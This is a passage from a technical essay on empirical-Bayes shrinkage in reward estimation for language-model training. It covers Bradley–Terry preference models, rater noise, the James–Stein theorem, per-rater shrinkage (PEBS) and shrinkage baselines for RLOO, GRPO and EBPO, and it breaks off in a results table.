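# Hierarchical priors over generator quality in reward estimation: noise reduction and the entrenchment of incumbent models

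## What a reward estimate measures and where its noise comes from

A reward estimate scores the quality of one response from a language model. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely, so errors in the rewards carry over into the trained model. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the reward can be exact. For most other requests, the reward depends on opinion, often from just one or two judges, and opinions about text are noisy.

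One remedy is to add other evidence, such as the record of the *generator*, the language model that wrote the response. A *hierarchical prior* uses this record. It assumes that the true qualities of one generator's responses scatter around that generator's average, and that the averages of different generators scatter around an overall average. The resulting estimate lies between the response's own rating and its generator's average. Statisticians call this pull toward the average *shrinkage*. The same method works with tasks in place of generators, pulling the estimate toward the average reward on a prompt or kind of prompt.

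### From opinions to rewards

Raters can score a response by itself or choose between two responses to the same prompt. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of rating for the same responses. For each prompt, three to five annotators scored each of two responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities, then chose the better one and marked how much better it was.

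A choice is not yet a number. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. It gives every item $i$ a hidden score $u_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ wins against $j$ to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \sigma(u_i-u_j), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

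If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Only the gaps between scores affect these probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary. The model also puts all items in a single order, so no set of scores can reproduce the choices of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

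Developers cannot ask people about every response that a model will write during training, so they train a *reward model*, a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. With comparison data, the training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all the pairs. This loss is large when the network scores the rejected response higher, and each update widens the gap in favour of the chosen one. With ratings, the training simply minimises the squared difference between the network's score and the rater's. Wang and Bukharin's group found little to choose between the two: their best regression model reached 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, and their best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch reached 92.7.

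The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the *policy*, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as REINFORCE updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Reward models can remain fairly accurate even when many of their training labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the pairs in four datasets, and the resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The models did become less confident, with predicted probabilities closer to 50%. They stayed accurate because they learned from thousands of pairs, across which random errors partly cancel. An estimate based on a single rating of one response doesn't have this advantage unless the estimator deliberately uses other responses too.

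### Many generators, few ratings per response

Preference datasets often mix responses from many generators. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each of 63,967 instructions. GPT-4, the only judge, scored each response once on each of four aspects, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, from 1 to 5. The dataset has 255,864 responses, or about 15,000 per generator.

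The PRISM data have the same structure, but the raters are human. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and rate each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. This produced 68,371 scored responses, an average of over 3,000 per model, each scored by one person. The data therefore give a fairly precise estimate of a generator's average quality but a poor estimate of any particular response's quality. This difference in precision is the reason to use the generator's average when estimating the quality of a single response.

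PRISM also provides some evidence that a model's average score helps estimate the reward of its individual responses. In the opening turn of a conversation, participants compared responses from up to four models. In later turns they compared two responses from the model they had just rated highest, and the scores were closer together. This would be expected if models differ in quality, but the evidence is limited because the later turns include only models the participant already liked.

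The Arena leaderboard scores models rather than individual responses. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the site reveals the models' names count. In February 2026, Arena, the company that runs the site, reported a total of more than 5 million votes. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes with the language models as the items, which gives each one a single score across all prompts. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a minimum of 1,000 votes for a model to appear in the ranking.

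More votes narrow the score's confidence interval. In a sample ranking in *Arena-Rank*, a description of Arena's code from when the company was called LMArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124, with a 95% interval of ±6.5 points, and a preview version of the same model scores 1098 ± 16. Arena also trains a reward model on its votes and uses it to give new models a provisional score within an hour. The same votes are therefore used for estimates of both models and individual responses.

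### What goes into one rating

To see what a generator's average can and can't reveal about a response, it helps to take a single rating apart. Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, does this by splitting a score into an overall mean plus an effect for each condition under which it arose. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the method to ratings that language models give. For a response $k$ by generator $i$ to a task of type $j$, and a rating $r$ of that response, the split is

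$$y_{ijkr} = \mu + \alpha_i + \tau_j + (\alpha\tau)_{ij} + \delta_{ijk} + \varepsilon_{ijkr}.$$

Suppose raters use a scale from 0 to 10 and the average over all models, $\mu$, is 6. Model A has thousands of ratings and averages 7, so its generator effect $\alpha$ is +1. Now A answers a legal question. Legal answers tend to score half a point below other answers, whichever model writes them, so the task effect $\tau$ is −0.5. A is better at law than its general level would suggest, and the generator-by-task effect $(\alpha\tau)$ adds 0.3. This answer is also 0.7 points better than A's average legal answer, so its own deviation $\delta$ is +0.7. The true quality is the sum of these terms, 7.5. The rater gives the answer a 6, so the rating noise $\varepsilon$ is −1.5.

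Nobody observes these parts separately. Averaging repeated ratings of the same response averages out $\varepsilon$ but leaves the other parts unchanged. Sampling repeated responses to the same question exposes $\delta$. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measures $\delta$ by having a model answer each question again with a new random seed, and calls the resulting variation "prediction noise". This variation is noise when ranking models, but rewarding a single response requires estimating its $\delta$, about which the generator's average gives no information.

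Here, the "true quality" of a response means the average score it would get if every eligible rater scored it many times. Differences in taste between raters therefore count as noise, even when nobody has made a mistake.

### How much raters disagree

Human raters often disagree, even when they are experts. In *GDPval* (2025), a test built from real professional tasks, specialists in the relevant occupation spent over an hour on each comparison of finished work and agreed with one another 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five gave the same label in about a quarter of cases.

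*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two preference datasets. Among pairs where at least one annotator saw more than a slight difference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of those in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements, so carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. A reward for the average user can treat such differences as noise, but a reward for one particular user can't, because it should measure that user's taste.

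Some datasets report much higher agreement, but the figure depends on how much the labels were filtered before it was computed. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after they kept only the three most similar annotations for each pair and removed pairs where even those three differed widely, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with no clear winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.890 for over 40,000 pairs from 17 generators, also after removing outliers and strong disagreements. These figures describe the filtered labels and give little indication of how reliable a single new rating is.

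People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Where the original preference had been slight, they did so in 17 of 29. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a good part of the noise would remain even if all raters shared the same taste.

AI judges are steadier, but a steady judge can still be biased by the order of the responses. The two small OpenAI models in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed their verdict on about 14% of reruns, and most of the flips came from a minority of hard questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tests newer judges and also swaps the order of the two responses. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 changed their verdict after a swap in about 2% of cases. Qwen 3 8B did so in 37%, although its verdicts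 barely changed across reruns in the same order (a reliability of 0.98). Averaging ten runs of that judge in one order would give a very stable number that still includes the order effect.

Human votes can also share a bias. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in ordinary chats favoured the response on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena now estimates and removes both effects when it fits its scores. Shrinkage does not correct such biases, because a bias that affects all of a generator's ratings also shifts their average.

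### Three generators and the price of borrowing

Suppose that in the legal question example, the noise in one rating has a variance of 3, so a typical rating misses the true quality by about 1.7 points. The true qualities of one generator's responses have a variance of 1, which covers everything that makes one of its responses better than another, including the task. The generators' averages also have a variance of 1 around the overall average of 6. If these parts are independent, their variances add up, so single ratings across the whole dataset have a variance of 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, three fifths of which is noise.

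These values are invented but not extreme. If two raters both score two responses from different generators, the true difference in quality has a variance of 4 and each rater's difference in scores has a variance of 10, so the two raters' differences correlate at 0.4. Weighted kappa behaves much like this correlation, and the unfiltered figures for human preferences fall on both sides of 0.4, with 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2 in Zhang's analysis, and the 0.489 above. If all the quantities are normally distributed, comparing one rating of each response identifies the better of two responses by the same generator only two times in three.

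An example with three generators shows the difficulty. Models A and B are *incumbents*, which means they have many ratings and established averages, of 7 and 5.5 respectively. Model C is a *newcomer* with no ratings. Its true average is 8, but nobody knows this yet. In this example, about one in 44 generators is that good.

Each of the three writes a response, and a single rater gives each response an 8. An estimator that ignores authorship estimates 8 for all three. One with a hierarchical prior pulls its estimate for A's response toward 7 and for B's toward 5.5, by an amount that depends on the variances. Over many responses this brings the estimates closer to the truth, because an 8 for B more often comes from a generous rater than from a brilliant answer. But when B does write a brilliant answer, the prior lowers its estimate because B wrote it. C has no average of its own, so the estimate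 for its response moves toward 6, although an 8 was typical of C. More ratings would improve the estimate for C, but whether C gets them may depend on its current estimate.

Pulling scores toward each generator's average reduces noise, but it also makes a response's score depend partly on which model wrote it. The question is when the gain in accuracy justifies this, and when the prior merely keeps incumbent models ranked highest.

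## How shrinkage works and how the data set its strength

How far an estimate should move from a response's rating toward its generator's average depends on two variances. Suppose a generator's average quality is $m$ and one of its responses has true quality $\theta$. A rater gives that response a score $y$, which misses $\theta$ by an error with variance $V$. The true qualities of the generator's responses vary around $m$ with variance $T$. Any compromise between the rating and the average has the form

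$$\hat\theta = (1-w)\,y + w\,m.$$

A larger $w$ lets in less of the rater's error but more of the gap between this response and its generator's average. If the error and the gap are independent, the mean squared error over many responses is

$$(1-w)^2\,V + w^2\,T.$$

This is smallest when $w$ equals the *shrinkage weight*

$$B = \frac{V}{V+T},$$

and the error is then $V(1-B)$. In the example of the three models, $V$ is 3 and $T$ is 1, so $B$ is 0.75. The table shows what different weights do to model B's response, which got an 8 from its rater and whose generator averages 5.5.

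| Weight on the average | Estimate | Error from the rating | Error from the gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 6.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 6.13 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 5.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from the generator's average. Giving every response that average and ignoring its rating cuts the error from 3 to 1, and using the rating as well cuts it to 0.75. But only the rating can help tell a generator's good responses from its bad ones.

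More ratings of the same response weaken the shrinkage, because the mean of $n$ independent ratings has noise variance $V/n$. Three ratings lower $B$ to 0.5, and nine lower both $B$ and the error to 0.25.

If the rating errors and the true qualities are both normally distributed, Bayes' rule leads to the same estimate. The density of $\theta$ given the rating is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\theta)^2}{2V}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\theta-m)^2}{2T}\right).$$

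Completing the square turns this product into a normal density with mean $(1-B)y+Bm$ and variance $V(1-B)$. Under these assumptions, no other estimate based on the rating has a lower mean squared error than this mean. The variance gives a margin of error. For model A's response, with a rating of 8 and a generator average of 7, the estimate is 7.25 with a standard deviation of 0.87.

The prior for model C, the newcomer, is centered on the overall average of 6. Quality varies both between generators and among one generator's responses, so $T$ is 2 and $B$ is 0.6. The estimate for C's response is 6.8, with a mean squared error of 1.2. The same rating of 8 gives estimates of 7.25 for A, 6.8 for C and 6.13 for B.

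As C collects ratings, the estimate of its average depends more on those ratings and less on the overall average. If $n$ of C's responses have one rating each, the mean of those ratings varies around C's true average with variance $4/n$. The best estimate of C's average then gives the overall average a weight of $4/(4+n)$. That weight is a half after four ratings, about 4% after a hundred, and negligible for an incumbent with thousands.

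### The James–Stein theorem

All of this assumes that the true values cluster around a known average with a known spread. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that shrinkage can reduce total error even without that assumption. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) reviews his result and the formula he and Willard James published in 1961.

Take $k$ independent, normally distributed scores $y_1,\dots,y_k$, where $k$ is at least 3. Each has its own true mean, and all have the same known variance $V$. Pick any fixed target $m$ and compute

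$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{(y_i-m)^2}{V},\qquad \hat B=\frac{k-2}{S},\qquad \hat\theta_i=(1-\hat B)\,y_i+\hat B\,m.$$

The expected total squared error of these estimates is below $kV$, the total for the raw scores, whatever the true means are. If every true mean equals the target, the expected total is $2V$, however large $k$ is. If the means lie far from the target, $S$ is large, $\hat B$ is close to 0 and the gain almost disappears. An estimator can also shrink toward the average of the scores, but it then needs at least four scores, and $k-3$ replaces $k-2$.

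The theorem does not guarantee a lower error for any single mean. In one dimension, no estimator beats the raw score for every possible true value, so a lower total error can come with a higher error for some means. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, note that the expected squared error for one mean can reach about $k/4$ times the raw score's.

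The guarantee also requires every error to count equally. According to Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, it fails if one error matters even twice as much as the average of the others. This limits its use for rewards, because an error on a response that training strongly reinforces can matter more than an error on one that has little effect.

Unequal variances can lead an estimator to shrink the most reliable figures the most. Morris and Lysy look at heart surgery results from 31 New York hospitals, with between 67 and 1,340 patients each. One estimator that keeps a James–Stein guarantee for such data moves the smallest hospital's figure 8% of the way to the state average and the largest hospital's all the way, even though the largest hospital's figure is the most reliable and should move the least. The same problem would arise in preference data whenever some responses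 have one rating and others have ten.

The formula $B=V/(V+T)$ puts the weights in the right order. With a spread estimated from the data, Morris and Lysy obtain weights of 93% for the smallest hospital and 44% for the largest. They assume that the hospitals' true values come from a common distribution, and they judge the estimator by its average error over that distribution. By this standard, shrinkage can reduce the error for every hospital as well as the total error. How much it helps in practice therefore depends on grouping things that are alike. Morris warns that adding a pitcher's batting average to those of 18 regular hitters would probably worsen the estimates for both the pitcher and the hitters.

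### Eighteen batters

Those hitters come from the best-known demonstration of shrinkage. Efron and Morris took 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season, and predicted their batting averages (the share of turns at bat that end in a hit) for the rest of the season. The noise variance of a batting average depends on the player's ability, so they first transformed the averages to a scale on which every player's noise variance is about 1.

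The estimated shrinkage weight was 0.791, so about a fifth of each player's distance from the group average of .265 remained. On the transformed scale, the total squared error in predicting the later averages was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, which were closer for 15 of the 18 players.

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
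| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Shrinkage did slightly worse than the raw average for Roberto Clemente. Efron and Morris deliberately included him because they expected an unusually good hitter to count against their method. They knew from earlier seasons how good he was, but the formula did not use that information. Thurman Munson's shrinkage estimate had the largest error, although that error was still only half that of his raw average.

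The weight is so high because luck over 45 at-bats varies much more than ability does among major league players. A response with one rating is in a similar position if the variances in the three-model example are realistic. Morris also lists applications outside baseball, from insurance pricing to false fire alarms in New York, and reports that shrinkage predicted new data better than the traditional method in each.

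### Estimating the average and the spread

When $m$ and $T$ are unknown, they can be estimated from the data. *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (Robbins, 1956) treated the true values as draws from an unknown distribution and proposed learning about that distribution from the many similar cases at hand. Robbins called this approach *empirical Bayes*. He mostly left the shape of the distribution open, so his approach needs a very large number of cases. The parametric version that Morris describes assumes a family of distributions, such as the normal, so that only the mean and variance remain to be estimated.

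The average of a generator's ratings estimates its mean $m$. Single ratings of different responses vary around $m$ with variance $V+T$, so subtracting the noise variance $V$ from the observed variance gives an estimate of the spread $T$. In the three-model example, one generator's ratings have a variance of 4, and subtracting the noise variance of 3 gives an estimate of 1 for $T$.

This only works if $V$ is known. A total variance of 4 could combine a noise variance of 3 with a true variance of 1, which gives $B = 0.75$, or a noise variance of 1 with a true variance of 3, which gives $B = 0.25$. To separate the two, somebody has to rate at least some responses more than once. UltraFeedback and PRISM have no such repeats, so we can't determine how strongly to shrink from their scores alone.

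Even when $V$ is known, the subtraction can give a negative number. Suppose a generator has ten responses with one rating each, $V$ is 3 and $T$ is 1. The observed variance of the ten ratings falls below 3 about a third of the time. With a hundred responses, this happens about 3% of the time. The usual remedy is to set a negative estimate of $T$ to zero, which makes $B$ equal to 1. All ten responses then get the same reward, although their true qualities differ. The formula for the remaining uncertainty, $V(1-B)$, also gives zero. Morris and Lysy point out that an interval based on this formula expresses 100% confidence in a value that is only a guess.

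Morris's version makes this less severe. Because $B$ is a convex function of $T$, random errors in the estimate of $T$ make $B$ too large on average. Morris therefore multiplies $B$ by $(k-3)/(k-1)$ when the mean is also estimated from the data. With ten responses the factor is 7/9, which caps $B$ at 0.78. Another option is to estimate a single $T$ from all generators together, which makes negative estimates rare but assumes that every generator is equally consistent.

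A fully Bayesian model goes further and treats the mean and the spread as uncertain too. Dennis Lindley and Adrian Smith set out such models in 1972 by giving the prior's own parameters a prior. Andrew Gelman and Jennifer Hill's 2007 textbook on multilevel models calls the result *partial pooling*, as opposed to complete pooling ($B=1$) and no pooling ($B=0$). The estimate averages over all plausible values of $B$. If $m$ is known, the variance of a true value given the data becomes

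$$V(1-\bar B)+v\,(y-m)^2,$$

where $\bar B$ is the average of $B$ over those plausible values and $v$ is its variance. An estimate that plugs in a single value of $B$ drops the second term, which grows with the distance from the average.

Morris and Lysy give an example with ten hospitals of similar size, on a scale where $V$ is 1 and the state average is 0. The best hospital scores 2.05, and with a $\bar B$ of 0.57, its estimate is 0.88. The standard deviation of that estimate is 0.79 under the full formula, but only 0.66 if we use the first term alone. The second term makes almost no difference for hospitals near the average, so the plug-in formula understates the uncertainty most for extreme cases.

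Morris approximates this extra term without a fully Bayesian model and applies the result to the 18 batters. His 95% intervals are 37% shorter than the conventional ones and contain all 18 later averages, while the conventional intervals contain all but Munson's.

### PEBS: shrinking the raters' scales

Raters also differ in how they use a scale. One person scores most responses between 70 and 90, and another uses the full range from 1 to 100. *PEBS* (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage; Raj, 2026) applies empirical Bayes to this problem, with raters instead of generators as the groups.

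The method starts with one reward model for everybody and predicts rater $j$'s score for response $i$ from the reward model's score $r_{ji}$:

$$s_{ji}=\alpha_j\,r_{ji}+\beta_j+\varepsilon_{ji}.$$

The slope $\alpha_j$ measures how widely rater $j$ spreads scores, and the offset $\beta_j$ measures how generous the rater is. PEBS first fits a separate line to each rater's scores by least squares. It then estimates how much the true slopes vary between raters by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes, setting any negative result to zero. It moves each fitted slope a fraction $B$ of the way toward the population average, where $B$ is the slope's sampling variance divided by the sum of that variance and the true variance between raters. The offsets are shrunk the same way. Estimates for raters with few scores shrink most because they are the least certain.

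Raj tested PEBS on 1,394 PRISM participants with at least six ratings each. The reward model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the participants' pooled preferences. In each of five rounds, Raj fitted the lines on four fifths of each person's ratings and predicted the rest. A single line for everyone had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 25.52 points on the 100-point scale. Separate lines without shrinkage reduced this to 23.73, and PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% below the single line's error.

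Most of that fall comes from fitting raters separately, which achieves 7.02% without shrinkage. Shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points, although it beats the unshrunk lines for 77% of raters. It matters more when data are scarce. PEBS overtakes the single line once a rater has five ratings, while unshrunk lines need about twenty to match the single line.

Most of the gain also comes from learning which raters are generous and which are harsh, and has little to do with the responses. Shrinking only the offsets gives a gain of 7.46%, about seven eighths of the total, and a gain of this kind appears even when the reward model's scores are randomly permuted and so contain no information about quality. Shrinking the slopes as well adds about one percentage point, and that part requires real reward scores.

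Removing differences in generosity still helps in estimating a response's quality, because those differences are part of the rating noise. On PRISM, the offsets account for roughly a fifth of the variance that the single line leaves unexplained. If a correction removed a fifth of the noise in the three-model example, $V$ would fall from 3 to 2.4 and $B$ from 0.75 to 0.71. The estimate could then give slightly more weight to the response relative to the model that wrote it.

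PEBS cannot change which of two responses a rater is predicted to prefer, as long as that rater's slope is positive. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. Training can still benefit, because many algorithms use the size of rewards as well as their order. In one of Raj's experiments, the uncorrected reward collapsed as reinforcement learning moved the policy away from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. In another, relabelling the preference pairs with corrected rewards and training a new Mistral-7B policy on them raised accuracy by 12.9 points on people not in the training data.

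PEBS improved predictions by 7.55% when predicting a person's later ratings from earlier ones, and by 5.88% when predicting ratings for a whole unseen conversation. On the second test, a rival method that groups users into learned types gained 8.13%. PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and with about three ratings per person it did worse overall than the single line. Shrinkage with the correct variances and a correct model would not do worse on average, so either the estimated variances or the model's assumptions must be wrong for such small samples. Error in the estimated spread between raters probably matters little in the full dataset, since it raised the expected squared error by only 0.2% in simulations with 1,394 raters.

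The normal model can also fail. A formula based on it predicted the PRISM gain almost exactly, at 8.43%. For MultiPref, where people choose on a five-point preference scale, it predicted 18%, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Reward data could have the same problem, since much of it consists of choices or short scales.

The worst failures came from a different use of the method, on HelpSteer2. That dataset does not identify its raters, so Raj treated five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. With reward models trained only on coherence, PEBS cut the error in predicting coherence by 42% when the base model was Phi-3-medium, but raised it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B, whose architecture is similar to Llama's. When the reward models were trained on verbosity instead, PEBS cut the coherence error by over 40% with both Llama-3-8B and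 Yi-1.5-34B. PEBS does not always fail with Llama models, since it also reduced the error on PRISM with a reward model based on Llama-3.2-3B.

In the two failed cases, the reward models gave nearly the same score to every response. A line fitted to almost constant scores has a very uncertain slope, which may explain the errors. Raj, however, treats the narrow range as a symptom and does not identify the cause.

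## Shrinking toward the task average in reinforcement learning

PEBS groups ratings by the person who gave them. Reinforcement learning more often groups rewards by prompt, and it needs to know the average reward that the policy earns on each one. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with reward $r$, the basic update moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

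The gradient $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ more probable. The number $b$ is the *baseline*, and $r-b$ is the *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

The baseline $b$ doesn't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the response. The probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so $\nabla\log\pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses, and so does its product with $b$. The baseline does affect the noise in the update, which is close to its minimum when $b$ equals the policy's true average reward on the prompt. The algorithm has to estimate that average.

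### Baselines from small groups

Older algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict this average. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. The policy answers the same prompt several times, and the group's mean reward serves as the baseline. The original version also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

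In GRPO, a response's own reward is part of its baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) applied to language models, compares each response's reward with the mean reward of the others, so the baseline is independent of the response. The difference is small in practice. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, including the response's own reward only shrinks the average update, by a quarter for groups of four and an eighth for groups of eight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says to expect RLOO to be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

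Both baselines are noisy when groups are small, and groups are usually small because generating text takes a lot of compute. When the total number of responses is fixed, larger groups also mean fewer prompts, which makes the update noisier, according to *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026).

Suppose model A, which averages 7, is the policy, and single ratings are its rewards. The true quality of A's responses has a variance of 1, and suppose half of that lies between prompts and half between answers to the same prompt. Rewards on one prompt then have a variance of 3.5, with 0.5 from differences between answers and 3 from rating noise. With four answers per prompt, the RLOO baseline is the mean of three rewards, so its error as an estimate of the prompt's true average has a variance of about 1.17. Using 7 as the baseline for every prompt would be more accurate, because the prompts'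 true averages have a variance of only 0.5 around 7.

### The shrinkage baseline

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine the two averages. Let $v$ be the noise variance of a prompt's mean reward and $s$ the variance of the true averages across prompts. The best weight on the batch average is

$$B=\frac{v}{s+v},$$

which is the formula $V/(V+T)$ again, with prompts in place of responses. The James–Stein theorem inspired the method, but its guarantee assumes normally distributed errors, and rewards for right and wrong answers are just ones and zeros. Zeng's group therefore derives the weight directly from the mean squared error, without assuming any particular distribution.

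A baseline built this way from all the rewards would include the reward of the response it applies to, which would bias the update. The final version leaves that response out at both levels. For answer $j$ to prompt $i$, in a batch of $n$ prompts with $m$ answers each, the baseline is

$$b_{ij}=(1-B)\,\bar r_{i,-j}+B\,\bar r_{-i},\qquad B=\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{s+v}.$$

Here $\bar r_{i,-j}$ is the mean reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the mean over all other prompts. The variance $v$ is now the average variance of rewards on one prompt divided by $m-1$. The factor $(n-1)/n$ accounts for the noise in the batch average. The algorithm also estimates $B$ from the other prompts only, so no part of the baseline depends on the response being scored. The average update therefore stays correct even though the baseline is biased toward the batch average.

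In the example with model A, $v$ is 1.17 and $s$ is 0.5, so $B$ is about 0.7. The table applies this weight to four answers to a legal question, with a batch average of 7.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Advantage with RLOO | Shrunken baseline | Advantage with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.00 | +3.00 | 6.40 | +1.60 |
| 6 | 5.67 | +0.33 | 6.60 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 6.00 | −1.00 | 6.70 | −1.70 |
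| 4 | 6.33 | −2.33 | 6.80 | −2.80 |

The four answers average 5.75, well below the batch, so shrinkage lowers all their advantages.

However, the algorithm doesn't use the ideal weight, because it sets $s$ to the variance of the prompts' observed means without subtracting the noise in those means. This avoids negative estimates but also keeps $B$ below about one half. In the example, $B$ would be about 0.38. The baseline's mean squared error would fall from 1.17 without shrinkage to 0.52, most of the way to the 0.35 achieved at the best weight.

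### What a better baseline gains

Zeng and colleagues report that the shrinkage baseline gave relative accuracy gains over RLOO of 2.3% to 5.5% on mathematics with four answers per prompt, and 4.8% to 15.2% on logic puzzles. They also compared it with five other baselines, using a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems and averaging the results over five random seeds. The shrinkage baseline performed best at every group size, but only by a narrow margin over the best rival.

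| Answers per prompt | Shrinkage baseline | Best of the five others |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 58.9% | 58.3% |

The method also worked with a reward model trained on preferences. After one epoch of training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had a win rate of 56.7% on the first version of Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, compared with 55.3% with RLOO. The win rates were 7.4% and 5.6% on the second version, and 23.4% and 20.2% on creative writing.

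Zeng's group attributes these gains to less noisy updates. In four experiments, the estimated gradient variance during training was between 11.2% and 67.1% lower than with RLOO. The upper figure is surprisingly high. The mean squared advantage is the variance of the rewards on a prompt plus the squared error of the baseline, and with RLOO that error makes up only $1/m$ of the total, where $m$ is the number of answers per prompt. By this rough count, even a perfect baseline could remove only half of the noise with two answers, a quarter with four and an eighth with eight. The training runs had produced different policies by the time of the measurements, which probably explains part of the difference.

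A more direct test held the policy fixed and compared each update with a precise estimate of the true gradient. Shrinkage cut the squared error of the updates by 12.5% with two answers, 8.6% with four and 5.7% with eight. The baseline's mean squared error fell much more, to 39%, 25% and 13% below RLOO's.

When groups are large, a more accurate baseline helps very little. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) describes an experiment that estimated baselines from 256 answers per prompt but trained on only 64 of them. The result was about the same as with baselines estimated from 64 answers. Training on all 256 did help, apparently because the policy explored more.

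At the other extreme, a policy may answer each prompt only once, leaving no other answers to that prompt to average. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the baseline from a weighted average of the rewards on other prompts. The weights depend on pass rates estimated in advance from the starting model's answers. In their test, the mean squared error was 69% lower than with a plain batch average, and also lower than GRPO's with eight answers per prompt. However, the answers collected in advance also take computing time, and they bring the total above one answer per prompt.

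Shrinkage also helps less when the prompts in a batch differ from one another. Zeng's group mixed two kinds of puzzle that the policy solved about equally often. A weight of about 0.4 still gave the least noisy gradient, but shrinkage cut the variance by only 5.3%, compared with 14.7% and 11.8% when each kind was used alone.

### EBPO and groups in which every answer fails

*EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but its method, empirical Bayes policy optimisation, keeps a running average of all the rewards seen so far in training, along with running estimates of the two variances. It moves the baseline from the group's mean toward this global average. The baseline includes the response's own reward, so unlike Zeng's, it is not exactly independent of the response.

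The main aim of EBPO is to learn from prompts on which every answer fails. In GRPO, the rewards in such a group are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. In EBPO, the baseline for such a group is $B$ times the global average, so every failed answer gets a negative advantage. If $B$ is 0.4 and the policy succeeds half the time overall, that advantage is −0.2.

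Han and colleagues argue that this penalises failures on easy tasks more than failures on hard ones. But the global average covers all prompts, so within one batch an impossible prompt and an easy one get the same penalty when every answer fails. The running average also drops out of the final calculation. After computing the advantages, the algorithm subtracts their mean over the batch, which leaves

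$$r-(1-B)\,\bar r_{\text{prompt}}-B\,\bar r_{\text{batch}}$$

before a final rescaling. The history of training still influences the weight $B$, but the target is the average of the current batch.

The choice of prompts in a batch therefore matters. For their main experiments, Han's group sorted the training data by topic, such as algebra or geometry. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

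| Answers per prompt | EBPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4% | 58.7% |
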